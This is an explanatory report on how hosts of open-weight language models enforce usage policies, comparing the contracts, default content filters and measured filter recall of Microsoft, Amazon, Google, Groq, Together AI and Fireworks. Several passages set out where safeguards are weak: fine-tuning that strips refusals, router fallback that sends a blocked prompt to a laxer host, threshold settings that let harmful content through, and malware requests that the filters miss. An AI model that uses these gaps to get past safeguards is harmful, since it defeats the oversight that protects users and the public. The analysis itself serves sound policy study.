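# Cloud and inference hosts as enforcement points for open-weight AI models

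## What does a company that hosts an open-weight model do, and what can it see?

A large language model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through training, in which they feed the model text and adjust the weights a little at a time until it predicts text well. Inference means running the trained model to answer a prompt. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best-known models private. These are called closed models, and customers can use them only through the developer or a company it has licensed. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download and run. Well-known open-weight families include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

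Downloading an open-weight model is easy, but running it well takes more work. In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models called gpt-oss. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the smaller one runs on a machine with 16 GB of memory, while the larger fits on a single 80 GB data-centre graphics processor. Whoever runs the model also has to install and patch the serving software and pay for the processor even when it is idle.

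Many customers would rather pay a host, a company that runs the model on its own machines and sells access to it. *What's an inference provider?* (Raphaelson, 2026) gives the usual reasons: an open-weight model on a host costs a fraction of what the newest closed models cost, it often answers faster, and an application can switch to another host when one has problems. Some hosts are the large cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which already rent businesses most of their computing. Others, such as Together AI, Groq and Fireworks, are specialists whose main business is serving models, mostly open-weight ones. Google Cloud alone offers twenty open language models as ready-made services, including models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta and OpenAI.

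### Why the safeguards fall to whoever runs the model

The developer of a closed model usually runs it too, so it can put filters around the model, monitor accounts and cut customers off. A developer that publishes the weights gives up most of that control. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse dangerous requests, and the downloaded weights retain that training. But OpenAI acknowledges in the model card that determined attackers could remove the refusals by fine-tuning the models (training them further on examples they choose), and that it could not then add protections or "revoke access". The download does not include ChatGPT's filters and account checks, and OpenAI writes that in some contexts developers and enterprises "will need to implement extra safeguards" to match them. Customers cannot buy access to a protected version from OpenAI, because it does not serve the gpt-oss models through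 its paid API or ChatGPT.

Meta takes much the same position. It tells developers, "You should deploy appropriate system level safeguards," and supplies some for free. One is Llama Guard 3, a guard model (a classifier that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe). Meta was dividing the work this way at least as early as its *Responsible Use Guide* (2024), in which it described the protections it had trained into Llama 3.1 and left developers to add the system-level ones.

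Advice addressed to "you" could apply to the host or to the maker of an application that buys from the host, and each can reasonably assume that the other has followed it. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of a workshop with GitHub in April 2024, warns of responsibility "falling through the cracks" in this way. It recommends assigning duties according to who can see how a model is used. A service that offers online inference has direct control and visibility, so it should monitor use and enforce its terms. Where people download a model and run it elsewhere, monitoring may be infeasible. The basic argument for treating hosts as enforcement points therefore assumes that hosts can see how models are used, which is true for some ways of using a model but much less so for others.

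### The path of one request

Suppose a student types a question into a homework app built on Llama. The app adds its own instructions and a secret key that identifies the app maker's account, then sends everything to a host. The host checks the key and may filter the prompt before feeding it to the model. It may also filter the answer. The host counts the tokens (the word fragments by which hosts measure and bill for text) and returns the answer to the app, which shows it to the student.

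The host handles three kinds of information in each exchange: the request, the response, and metadata such as the time, the sender's network address and the size of the input. Javadi, Cloete and colleagues set out these categories in *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (2020). They were writing about image recognition and similar services, before chatbots were common, but the technical setup has not changed much. They also pointed out that providers, who bill by the call, must already do some monitoring, if only for their accounts.

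The host has no direct relationship with the student, who has agreed to the app's terms and probably doesn't know which host answers the questions. The app maker holds the contract with the host, and Meta's connection is the licence that comes with the weights. On Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI models, outside developers of hosted models set the licence terms and the price, customers accept those terms, and Microsoft runs the machines. According to Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*, Microsoft may give the developer the customer's contact details and volume of use. It does not pass on prompts or answers, so the company that wrote the safety guidance does not learn from Microsoft what its model is used for.

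Requests often reach the host through a router, a service that passes each request to one of many hosts. Hugging Face, a company best known for its public library of models, runs a router that handles billing and lets app makers use a host without having an account there. The host then knows its customer only through Hugging Face. Another router, OpenRouter, sends a scrambled identifier for the individual user when a host requires one, but only if the app has supplied an identifier to scramble. Otherwise, all of the app's users share a single identity, and the host can't block one abuser without blocking everyone else on the app.

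Routers can also unintentionally undo a host's refusal. To handle breakdowns, OpenRouter automatically tries the next host when one returns an error, without the user noticing. If a host blocks a prompt by returning an error, OpenRouter may therefore send that prompt to a host with laxer rules. However, hosts listed on OpenRouter can report accounts that abuse their services.

The router can see the text passing through it but might not store any of it. By default, OpenRouter stores token counts and timings but not prompts, except in cases of suspected child sexual abuse material, which it screens for in transit. According to its *Security & Compliance* notes, Hugging Face also does not store the requests it routes or the responses, though it keeps debugging logs for up to 30 days.

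### Four routes to the same weights

A homework app that calls a shared service is one of four settings in which the same Llama file can answer the same question. The provider can see less in each successive setting.

| Route | Who runs the model | What the provider can see | What the provider can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed API (a shared service; the customer only sends prompts) | The host | Account, payment, token counts, the text of prompts and answers as they pass | One prompt or answer, one account, or a model for all customers |
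| Dedicated deployment (a copy for one customer in the host's cloud) | The host, or host and customer together | Account, payment, traffic volume; text too, if the host's own systems relay it | The deployment or the account; single prompts only if the host builds in a filter |
| Rented compute (bare machines on which the customer installs the model) | The customer | Account, payment, processor load | The machine or the account |
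| Own hardware | The customer | Nothing | Nothing |

Microsoft sells the first two side by side. In the older version of Foundry, the managed API is called "serverless". Microsoft hosts the model and handles each prompt, and for language models it by default turns on a filter for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The customer can turn it off with a toggle, and the filter does not apply to customers who call the model through a programming interface other than the standard one.

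"Managed compute" is Microsoft's name for dedicated deployment. In the older version, the customer put the weights on dedicated virtual machines that it had to maintain. In June 2026 Microsoft announced a new version, still in preview, that removes most of this work. According to Microsoft's *Announcing Foundry Managed Compute* (2026), the customer picks a model and a type of processor, and Microsoft supplies and patches everything underneath. Microsoft charges $3.95 an hour for each Nvidia A100 processor and $7.91 for each newer H100. It collects the number of requests, the share that succeeded, the response times and the token counts. Microsoft states that its built-in content filters "aren't part of the managed compute data path" during the preview, so customers who want filtering must call Microsoft's filtering service from their own application.

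The announcement suggests that Microsoft could filter requests here even though the deployment is private. To speed up answers, Microsoft computes a short fingerprint of the opening of every request and sends requests with the same opening to the same copy of the model. The software that computes the fingerprint must have access to the prompt. The missing filter therefore looks like a product decision that Microsoft could reverse when the preview ends.

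The decision matters more now that filtered and unfiltered models share one web address and one set of credentials, so an application can switch between them by changing a model name in its code. Microsoft keeps some control over which models are available, because customers of the preview choose from a catalogue it curates. It lists five steps for the Hugging Face models in that catalogue, covering popularity, licences, malicious code, safe storage and performance. None of them tests what a model will say to someone with bad intentions. At launch, Microsoft also planned to let customers bring their own weights, which are harder for a host to vet when only one customer has ever used them.

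Other hosts of dedicated deployments also limit what they do with customers' text. Hugging Face promises in the *Security & Compliance* notes for its dedicated service that it stores none of the content sent to a customer's deployment and keeps logs for 30 days. Text can pass through a host's systems without the host inspecting or keeping it. Some hosts now offer confidential inference, which uses protected hardware to prevent the host itself from reading the prompts.

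Some providers rent out compute and leave customers to run the models themselves. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), such a provider has billing records and basic technical data on how hard the hardware is working. From these it can probably tell large-scale training from large-scale inference and estimate how much computation a customer has used. It cannot establish which model is running, or for what purpose, without looking directly at the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues rate closing an account as highly feasible and already common, and blocking a particular model as currently impossible without that kind of inspection.

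The paper covers companies that train frontier models on thousands of processors and excludes ready-made model services. A company that rents out processors is probably in a worse position to detect open-weight misuse than the paper describes. A customer running gpt-oss on one rented processor uses too little computing power to stand out, and the load on the processor looks the same whether the model is drafting lesson plans or phishing emails.

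When someone runs an open-weight model on their own hardware, no hosting provider is involved. The smaller gpt-oss model can run in 16 GB of memory, which many ordinary laptops have. Microsoft tells customers who download a model from its catalogue that they are responsible for how they process data with it, and Microsoft has no further involvement after the download.

### What a host can do about misuse

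A host has four levers: contract, filter, monitoring and suspension.

A host's cheapest control is its contract with customers. A usage policy sets out what customers may not do, and it can cover a rented machine as easily as a managed API. The policy can't detect breaches by itself, so a host that cannot see prompts will usually hear of one from someone else, such as a victim or the police.

A filter checks one prompt or answer at a time and can block it before anyone reads it. Filters need access to the text, so they are found on managed APIs and on dedicated deployments where the host chooses to install them. They are poor at catching a customer who splits a harmful project into requests that look innocent.

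Monitoring looks for patterns across many requests. Javadi and colleagues gave the example of a customer who sends face-recognition requests at a very high rate, possibly a sign of mass surveillance, and they stressed that such signals indicate misuse but don't prove it. Someone therefore has to follow up. For the models it sells under its own terms, Microsoft runs algorithms that look for recurring signs of abuse. It may then have other AI models review a sample of the customer's prompts and answers, and it brings in human reviewers where necessary.

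Any provider can suspend a customer's account, even a data center landlord that sees only electricity use and invoices. But suspension can also cut off innocent users, because the account usually belongs to an application rather than a person. If one student in ten thousand uses a homework app to write malware, the host may have to choose between tolerating that student and cutting off everyone else, unless the app maker has passed along an identifier that distinguishes that student.

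## Whose rules bind the user of a hosted open-weight model?

Up to four sets of rules apply when a student types a question into a homework app built on Llama. The host has a general usage policy for everything it sells, and many hosts add a policy for AI. Meta attaches conditions to Llama, which the host passes on to its customers. The app maker writes terms for the people who use the app.

The student has agreed only to the app's terms, so each of the other companies has to enforce its rules on the student through the company below it. The host holds the app maker responsible for what the app's users do, and the app maker has to deal with the student.

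### Amazon, Microsoft and Google

Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2025), adds a Responsible AI Policy to its general Acceptable Use Policy, and it covers other developers' models as well as Amazon's own. It prohibits disinformation, invasion of privacy, using someone's voice or likeness without consent, harm to minors, harassment, getting around safety filters, and weapons that kill without human control. Customers also may not "facilitate or allow others" to do these things, so the policy indirectly reaches people who use a model through a customer's service. Customers must tell Amazon how they intend to use a model if it asks.

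The developer's terms come separately, and on Bedrock, Amazon's managed API, they differ greatly between closed and open-weight models. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic sells its closed Claude models there under a long agreement with the customer. The customer must follow Anthropic's usage policy and cooperate when Anthropic wants to verify the customer's identity or use of the model. Anthropic can suspend a customer that it reasonably believes has broken the rules. Amazon is the seller of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models, and the developer's terms for these consist of six links to Hugging Face, five to licence files and one to a model's home page. Nothing there lets Alibaba question or suspend a customer.

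Microsoft's AI policy is much longer. Version 2.0 of its Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct, dated April 2025, sets out 21 restrictions on use, followed by a list of forbidden content that runs from gore to sexual solicitation. Customers building applications must also detect fraudulent users, put strong technical controls on inputs and outputs, and give people a way to report abuse. Microsoft requires by contract some of the safeguards that Meta only recommends to developers.

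When Microsoft itself sells Llama models, it includes Meta's conditions in the customer's agreement and names Meta as a third-party beneficiary, so Meta can enforce them even though it is not the seller. Customers may not use Llama for activities that risk death or bodily harm, including military work and espionage. They need Meta's permission if their products have more than 700 million monthly users, and they must display "Built with Llama".

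Hosting probably gives Meta a firmer legal claim than a download does. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024), a comparison of 30 developers' policies, points out that open-weight licences are a type of copyright licence and that it is unclear whether copyright covers model weights. A developer relying on the licence attached to a download may therefore have little to enforce, but a Foundry customer has accepted Meta's conditions in a commercial contract. Meta would still rarely know when to use its claim, because Microsoft does not show model developers the prompts.

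Black Forest Labs, which makes image models, requires its customers on Foundry to bind their own users to terms that protect Black Forest Labs at least as well as its own do. If the company reasonably suspects one of those users of a breach, the customer must cut that user off immediately. Customers must also filter or review the images for unlawful content and monitor their users for abuse.

Some models on Foundry fall outside this arrangement. Microsoft classes Anthropic's models and open models from Hugging Face or Fireworks as "Non-Microsoft Products" that it has not evaluated. Fireworks AI advertises that it runs inside Foundry "under Microsoft's terms" and not as a third-party vendor. Both statements could be true, since Fireworks is describing its service and Microsoft is describing the models. But a customer who read only the Fireworks page could easily assume that Microsoft had vetted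 the model.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) applies only to Google services that refer to it. Its rules fall under four headings: dangerous or illegal activities; security; sexual, violent or hateful content; and misinformation. It lists spam, phishing and malware under security and prohibits content created for pornography, according to extracts in PPC Land's *Google updates prohibited use policy for generative AI with clearer guidelines*. Google Cloud's general policy (2025) applies to all its cloud services and bars illegal, invasive and fraudulent uses, among others.

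Google also "may make exceptions" to these rules for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm, according to 9to5Google, which noted that Google gave no further detail. A customer whose business depends on an exception would want a firmer commitment.

### The specialist hosts

Groq, a specialist host unrelated to xAI's Grok models, has a policy that closely resembles Amazon's. Several clauses that Groq (2025) adopted in October 2025 match Amazon's almost word for word, including the one on weapons and the one requiring customers to explain their intended uses on request. Groq adds some prohibitions, such as those on offensive cyber operations and unsolicited mass email.

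Like Amazon, Groq forbids customers to bypass its protections, but its rule covers "abuse protections or safety mechanisms, if any". The words "if any" mean that Groq has not promised a safety mechanism, and customers cannot tell from the contract whether one exists.

Groq also lets customers with adequate safeguards and a lawful business or research purpose request exceptions, and granting one request does not oblige it to grant others. Groq could use this procedure, together with its right to ask about intended uses, as the basis for a know-your-customer check, but the policy does not require it to question any customer.

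Together AI puts its restrictions in its terms of service, which it updated in May 2026. Customers may not use the service to communicate material that is libellous, obscene, pornographic, harmful to minors or unlawful, or that encourages crime. The terms contain no clause on disinformation, weapons or automated decisions about people's lives. They also ban sending Together AI any medical or financial information "of any nature", which, read literally, rules out an app that explains blood-test results. Some customers probably break this rule without noticing.

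Together AI also gives the developer's terms priority over its own if the two conflict. It presumably did this to comply with stricter licences such as Llama's, but the clause could also weaken Together AI's own rules. If a developer's licence permits any use, a customer selling pornography could argue that it overrides Together AI's ban. Together AI could reply that the terms don't conflict, because the customer can comply with both by not producing pornography. Together AI's argument seems stronger, since permission to use the weights does not include a right to have someone else run them. Still, a host that wants its own rules to hold for every model would do better to say that the stricter rule applies.

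Fireworks keeps the most discretion. The April 2026 *Acceptable Use Policy* record from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, includes Fireworks' bans on illegal, fraudulent and deceptive uses, on promoting hatred or violence, and on anything "harmful or objectionable (in our sole discretion)". Fireworks has since issued terms dated July 10, 2026, but the change highlighted in ConductAtlas' *Fireworks AI Terms of Service* concerns compulsory arbitration, so the rules on use may well be the same. The catch-all ban lets Fireworks act against a new kind of misuse without rewriting its terms, but a customer with an unusual, lawful product cannot know in advance whether Fireworks will allow it.

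### When the developer forbids nothing

Many open-weight models use MIT or Apache 2.0, two standard software licences. Both let anyone use, change and redistribute the work, mainly on condition that the copyright notice and licence text stay with it. Neither lists forbidden uses. Klyman gave Mistral's Mixtral-8x7B and xAI's Grok-1 as examples of models under Apache 2.0, and Microsoft's Phi-2 as an example under MIT.

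If an open-weight model's licence doesn't restrict how it is used, the host's policy is the only restriction apart from the law and any terms the application adds. For example, Alibaba released the Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0, so the licences Amazon links to don't limit what a customer may do with the models.

Some developers apply strict rules to their own services but none to the weights they release. Klyman counted 38 kinds of prohibited use in Mistral's terms for its own services, but Mistral released Mixtral-8x7B under the Apache license with no usage policy. Similarly, xAI placed no restrictions on the use of Grok-1, but customers who buy Grok models through Foundry must follow xAI's acceptable use policy, which xAI has the right to enforce.

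Permissive licences also let hosts compete by forbidding less. If a customer's business breaks one host's policy on an Apache-licensed model, the customer can look for a more permissive host and get exactly the same weights. A closed model's rules apply on every host, so a business that breaks Anthropic's policy gains nothing by moving from Amazon to Databricks. Databricks' *Applicable model developer licenses and terms*, for instance, pairs Claude with Anthropic's usage policy and Llama with Meta's, and leaves customers responsible for complying.

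### Three uses under five policies

How much the choice of host matters depends on the use. Three customers, each running an Apache-licensed model, illustrate this. A security firm, with its client's permission, uses the model to find vulnerabilities in the client's network and write code to exploit them. An app offers sexual role-play in text to adults. A political campaign sends truthful, individually tailored messages to a million voters. The table applies each host's AI policy (for Together AI, its terms of service) but not the general cloud policies or the law. The verdicts are interpretations, and a host might read its own clauses differently.

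| Host | Authorised security test | Sexual role-play between adults | Truthful political persuasion at scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Yes, but the clause on circumventing "safety filters" applies if the tester has to trick the model out of a refusal | Yes. The sexual clauses cover minors and "non-consensual sexual imagery" | Yes. The relevant clause covers "intentional disinformation or deception" |
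| Microsoft | Probably. The clause on "Active malware or exploits" covers "unlawful" attacks | No. Usage restriction 13 bars erotic chatbots, and a content rule bars sexually explicit material | Yes, if the messages disclose that AI wrote them (requirement 3) and come from no fake accounts (clause on deception) |
| Google | Doubtful. The security heading covers phishing and malware | No, under the heading on sexually explicit content, unless Google makes an exception | Yes. The last heading covers misinformation and misleading activities |
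| Groq | No, without an exception. The clause on unauthorised access includes "any offensive cyber operations" | Probably. The clause on explicit content covers what is "illegal", but another bars "offensive" purposes | Not by unsolicited mass email, which has its own clause; otherwise yes |
| Together AI | Probably. Section 4.3 protects Together AI's own systems, though it also bars sending malware through the API | No. Section 4.2 bars obscenity and pornography | Yes. Section 4.2 covers libel and unlawful material |

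The hosts differ most on sexual role-play. Amazon and Groq appear to allow it, while Microsoft specifically prohibits customers from building it. Klyman found in 2024 that the only sexual uses Meta prohibited were those related to prostitution or sexual violence. A customer subject to several policies has to satisfy all of them, so a role-play app running Llama on Foundry could comply with Meta's rules and still break Microsoft's.

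The security test is harder to judge because its legitimacy depends on whether the client gave permission, which the prompt alone can't establish. An attacker and a hired tester can send the same request. Microsoft's clause depends on whether the attack is unlawful, so applying it properly would also take more than reading the prompt. Groq forbids the activity but invites requests for exceptions, so the customer has to come forward with an explanation. That rule seems more workable, provided Groq looks into the explanations.

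None of the five hosts forbids political persuasion as such. Klyman found that nine of the 30 developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, prohibited political content such as campaigning or lobbying, while Amazon, Google and Meta did not. At that time, a political campaign that could not use Claude could have run a permissively licensed model on Amazon without breaking Amazon's AI policy. Together AI's current terms do not even have a general clause against deception, so a misleading political message that broke no law would apparently comply.

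### When the user does not know which model is answering

On March 19, 2026, Cursor, which makes a popular AI coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2 to more than a million daily users. It promoted the model's "frontier-level coding intelligence" but did not mention that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Beyond the source code* (Yuskeselieva, 2026) describes how an independent developer found the connection within hours in responses from Cursor's API. A Cursor co-founder acknowledged that the omission was a mistake. Moonshot called the arrangement "an authorized commercial partnership".

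Cursor reached Kimi through Fireworks, so at least three sets of terms were involved. Moonshot had released the weights under a modified MIT licence that requires attribution for large-scale commercial use. Fireworks had terms with Cursor, and Cursor had terms with the programmers who used it. Since Cursor had not named the model, programmers had no reason to look up Moonshot's licence, and even less reason to consider what Fireworks might object to.

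In this case the programmers' ignorance probably did little harm, because the attribution duty concerned Cursor's product and not what a programmer did with it. Yuskeselieva leaves open whether Cursor met the duty. If Cursor had built on Llama, Meta's terms would have included restrictions on dangerous uses, and a programmer could have broken one without any way of knowing it existed unless Cursor's own terms repeated it. Black Forest Labs requires its customers on Foundry to do roughly that, but Microsoft's terms for Llama contain no equivalent duty to write terms for end users.

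Yuskeselieva blames the way hosts deliver models. Someone who downloads a software package normally gets the licence file with it, whereas someone who uses a hosted model receives only its answers. She cites as evidence a February 2026 audit by Jewitt and colleagues of models and applications on Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub. The audit found that 95.8% of models with a permissive label lacked the licence text that such licences require, and only 5.75% of applications preserved a compliant notice from the model they used. These figures are weak evidence about hosting, because the audit traced published models and code. It mostly shows that developers neglect licence notices even when they have the files.

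She proposes that services tell every downstream user which model they are using, its licence and its attribution conditions. That would have prevented the Composer 2 embarrassment. It would do less about misuse, because when a model has a permissive licence, the restrictions on use come from the host's rules, which this disclosure would not cover.

### Many rules, little disclosure

Hosts that carry many developers' models also take on many different usage policies. Klyman's study, which used data from April 2024 and is now dated, found 127 distinct kinds of prohibited use across 30 developers' policies. Anthropic listed 69 of them, while the Technology Innovation Institute, an Abu Dhabi developer, listed 6. Open-weight developers averaged 24.5 prohibitions, compared with 20 for closed developers. One of Klyman's explanations is that open-weight developers often cannot enforce their policies,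 so they lose little by making them longer.

Klyman also measured how often pairs of developers' policies agreed on whether to prohibit something. At the time, Amazon distributed models from Anthropic and several other developers, and Anthropic's policy matched each of the others on less than 60% of the categories. To enforce all their policies, Amazon would have needed a separate system for each one, or a single policy that applied the strictest developer's rule to every model. Tools for filtering particular categories of prompts already existed, but Klyman found little evidence that hosts were using them to enforce developers' policies. Permissive licences make enforcement simpler, since a host has only its own policy to enforce.

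A policy can have some effect even if nobody enforces it. Klyman expected companies to comply with such terms for fear of being sued, but thought the terms were unlikely to change the average individual's behavior much. This suggests that a host's policy does more to shape which products businesses build than to stop a determined individual customer. For that customer, it matters whether the host looks for breaches and closes accounts.

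Developers disclosed little about how they enforced their use policies. Stanford CRFM's post *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) drew on a 2023 survey of ten leading developers. All ten published what they permitted and prohibited, but three disclosed how they enforced their policies and two gave users any justification when they did so. The survey did not cover hosts, whose own documents are no more informative. Amazon and Groq reserve the right to investigate violations, and Together AI reserves the right to monitor use, but the documents don't explain how or how often they do so.

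## Which hosts filter prompts and answers by default, and how much do the filters catch?

Few of these hosts back their usage policy with a filter that is on by default. Microsoft does so for the open-weight language models it sells under its own terms. Google did so for earlier Llama models but not for Llama 4. The specialist hosts mostly leave filtering to their customers.

### From prompt to block

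Suppose a student asks the homework app how to hurt a classmate, and the app runs on a Llama model hosted by Microsoft. Before the model receives the prompt, Microsoft's classifiers rate its severity as safe, low, medium or high, separately for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. By default, if any rating is medium or higher, Microsoft blocks the prompt from reaching the model and sends the app an error code with a description of the rule. Otherwise the model writes an answer, the classifiers rate it in the same way, and the app receives either the answer or an error.

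Checking the answer as well as the prompt catches some requests that looked innocent, such as one for a short story that turns into a set of instructions. Llama Guard can also check both prompts and answers. It is a language model trained to reply "safe" or "unsafe", and a host can compare the probability it assigns to "unsafe" with a threshold.

A lower threshold blocks more content, but Microsoft has the labels reversed in its current guide. It calls the low setting, which flags everything from low severity upwards, "Least restrictive", and the high setting, which flags only the most severe content, "Most restrictive". A customer who relied on these labels to make the filter stricter would loosen it instead.

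A filter can fail in two ways, so it takes two numbers to describe how good it is:

- Recall = harmful texts flagged ÷ all harmful texts.
- False-positive rate = harmless texts flagged ÷ all harmless texts.

Lowering a filter's threshold usually raises both its recall and its false-positive rate. Because most traffic is harmless, even a small false-positive rate means many harmless prompts are blocked. Suppose a host serves a million prompts a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. A filter with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would stop 800 of the harmful prompts and miss 200. It would also block 9,990 harmless prompts, which is more than nine in ten of all the prompts it blocked.

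### Who may turn Microsoft's filter off

Besides the four kinds of harm, Microsoft's default filters check prompts for jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its rules) and answers for copied text and code.

Microsoft has published two rules on switching the filter off. *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)* says customers can disable it for a single endpoint with the toggle described earlier. Microsoft's current guide lets only approved customers turn it off. Under the company's access policy, any customer may change the thresholds, but turning the filter partly or fully off requires approval, and only customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme can apply.

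The difference seems to depend on the product. The toggle applies to models that customers deploy as serverless endpoints in the older "classic" portal, while the approval rule covers models that Microsoft classes as "sold by Azure" in the current Foundry. The boundary is unclear because the classic document also has "Models sold by Azure" in its title, but a customer starting on the current portal should expect the stricter approval rule.

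Microsoft treats open-weight and closed models the same within that class, which includes all the OpenAI models it offers through its Azure OpenAI service and selected models from Meta, DeepSeek, Mistral and others. The rules depend on who sells the model. In 2025, for example, Microsoft sold Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B itself and offered the rest of the Llama family as partner models, so two Llama models on the same platform could come under different rules.

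Any customer can raise the thresholds to high without approval, and the filter then lets medium-severity content through. Microsoft's definition of medium severity includes "depictions of seeking and executing harmful instructions".

Agents are models that plan steps and use tools such as a web browser. If a customer assigns a guardrail to an agent, that guardrail completely replaces the one on the underlying model. In Microsoft's example, if an agent's guardrail has no violence check on tool calls, Microsoft doesn't scan for violence in what the agent sends to its tools or in what they return, whatever the customer set for the model. Scanning of tool traffic is still in preview and works only for agents built in Microsoft's own agent service.

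### The other hosts

Fireworks AI states in *Model security*, "By default, we don't apply any guardrails to LLM models." It suggests that customers use Llama Guard or buy filtering from an outside gateway.

Customers who reach Fireworks through Foundry get a different default, because Microsoft applies its standard guardrail unless they select another. According to Fireworks AI, Foundry customers use the same programming interface and model catalogue as its direct customers. So Kimi K2.5 could run on Fireworks' machines with or without a filter, depending on whether the customer bought access through Microsoft or directly from Fireworks.

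Unlike Microsoft, Google has reduced its default filtering. Google Cloud's *Fully-managed Llama models*, last updated in September 2025, says that the managed Llama 4 service "doesn't use Llama Guard, unlike previous versions". Customers who want Llama Guard must deploy it themselves and send prompts and answers to it. Google doesn't explain the change, but it lists two limits that may be the reason: Llama Guard accepts less text than Llama 4, and it can handle only one image, at the start of the prompt, while Google lets Llama 4 customers send three.

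Amazon sells a filter called Bedrock Guardrails but appears to leave it off until a customer sets it up. AWS's *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock* attributes refusals to the model developer's safety training and usage policy and to Amazon's own abuse detection. Guardrails is not among these causes, though it probably would be if it screened all customers' traffic.

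Together AI offered filtering early. In December 2023, it announced that customers could add Llama Guard to any of more than 100 open models by setting one request parameter, "safety_model" (*Filter responses of any model with Llama Guard*, 2023). It later offered VirtueGuard, a commercial guard model from Virtue AI, which it said customers could also add with a single parameter.

Those options have since shrunk. Together AI's *Deprecations* records the removal of five Llama Guard models from the shared service between March 2025 and August 2026, ending with Llama Guard 4. Its *VirtueGuard Text Lite* page now carries a notice that this model is not available there either. The company's API reference, *Create chat completion*, still includes the parameter and directs customers to a list of moderation models. Together AI may still offer other guard models, but an app maker who followed the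 2023 instructions today would be requesting one that the company withdrew more than a year ago.

Groq has also stopped offering Llama Guard 4, if a reseller's listing is right. LLM Gateway's *Llama Guard 4 12B* shows Groq's copy as deactivated since March 29, 2026. That would be consistent with Groq's usage policy, in which the company promises no safety mechanism.

Dedicated deployments usually come without a filter, as does managed compute in the older version of Foundry, where Microsoft bills separately for the filtering service. Together AI doesn't offer Llama Guard 4 as an on-demand dedicated deployment. Customers who reserve capacity for Fireworks models through Foundry are an exception, since they get Microsoft's standard guardrail unless they choose another.

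| Service | Default for open-weight language models | What the customer can change |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, models sold by Azure | Four kinds of harm at medium severity, plus checks for jailbreaks and copied material | Thresholds freely; off only with approval |
| Microsoft, classic serverless | Four kinds of harm at medium severity | Off with a toggle |
| Microsoft, managed compute | None | Can call the filtering service separately |
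| Fireworks through Foundry | Microsoft's standard guardrail | Can select another guardrail |
| Fireworks directly | None | Can add a guard model or gateway |
| Google, managed Llama 4 | No Llama Guard (as of September 2025) | Can deploy Llama Guard separately |
| Amazon Bedrock | Apparently none | Can set up Bedrock Guardrails |
| Together AI | None | Can name a guard model in each request, but no longer Llama Guard |
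| Groq | None promised in its policy | Llama Guard 4 apparently withdrawn |

### Weapons and hacking

Microsoft's four categories come from content moderation, which usually aims to keep people from reading upsetting material. They are less suited to stopping people from learning how to do something dangerous.

Microsoft's violence category covers weapons, terrorism and stalking, but text that uses violent terms in scientific, medical or similar professional contexts is rated "safe". A question about making a nerve agent, phrased like a chemistry exercise, might therefore get a lower severity score than a teenager's crude threat. The jailbreak check wouldn't help, because the question contains no attempt to trick the model.

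None of the four categories covers hacking. The default code check looks for copies of published code, so malware written from scratch would pass. A request for ransomware is likely to get through unless its wording is violent or hateful.

### What the filters catch

The broadest independent comparison comes from Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*. They collected more than 150 safety policies from eight fields, including social media, finance, law and cybersecurity, and extracted over 1,000 rules. They had language models with weak safeguards write texts that broke each rule, and paired these with harmless texts on the same topics so that a filter couldn't do well just by reacting to alarming words. The set has more than 100,000 examples.

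They ran 19 filters on it, including Bedrock Guardrails and Azure AI Content Safety, which supplies the classifiers in Microsoft's guardrails. The table gives the recall of these two and of two open-weight guard models that any host could run, Meta's Llama Guard 4 and IBM's Granite Guardian.

| Filter | Social media (messaging) | Finance | Code generation | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Content Safety | 12.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% |
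| Bedrock Guardrails | 27.9% | 53.0% | 37.4% | 79.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 54.8% | 60.6% | 29.0% | 75.9% |
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 81.6% | 86.0% | 54.6% | 90.0% |

Microsoft's filter missed more than 98% of the cybersecurity examples, in large part because it has no category for hacking or fraud. Its low score on social media is harder to excuse. Platform rules cover some things the filter isn't designed to detect, such as impersonation and misinformation, but they also cover hate speech and harassment, which the filter is meant to catch.

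Amazon's filter did far better on cybersecurity, catching most hacking content, but customers apparently have to set it up and may never do so. Microsoft's filter is on by default but does little about hacking.

Two of the paper's nine authors work at Virtue AI, which advertises its own filter, VirtueGuard, as faster than Amazon's and Microsoft's. The authors published their data and code, so rivals can check the work. The examples are synthetic, and the scores depend on each filter's settings. Stricter thresholds would give a customer higher recall but more false alarms.

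False alarms were common too. On social-media texts, the 19 filters caught an average of about 48% of the harmful ones, and about 70% of the texts they flagged were harmful. Kang and colleagues deliberately made the harmless texts hard to classify, so the filters should wrongly flag a smaller share of harmless prompts in ordinary traffic. But half of their examples were harmful, and the share on a real host is presumably tiny, which raises the proportion of blocks that are wrong.

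A commercial test supports them on malware. PointGuard AI, an AI security testing company, tried DeepSeek-R1 on Azure with and without Microsoft's filters. *DeepSeek with & without Azure Guardrails* reports that the filters cut the failure rate from 37.6% to 5% on jailbreaks and from 14.8% to 4% on toxic content, but only from 96.7% to 93.8% on malware. The company has an interest in finding gaps, and some of its results look odd. For example, it reports that the filters eliminated hallucinations (confident false statements), which a harm filter has no obvious way of doing, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The malware result is easier to believe because the filters have no malware category.

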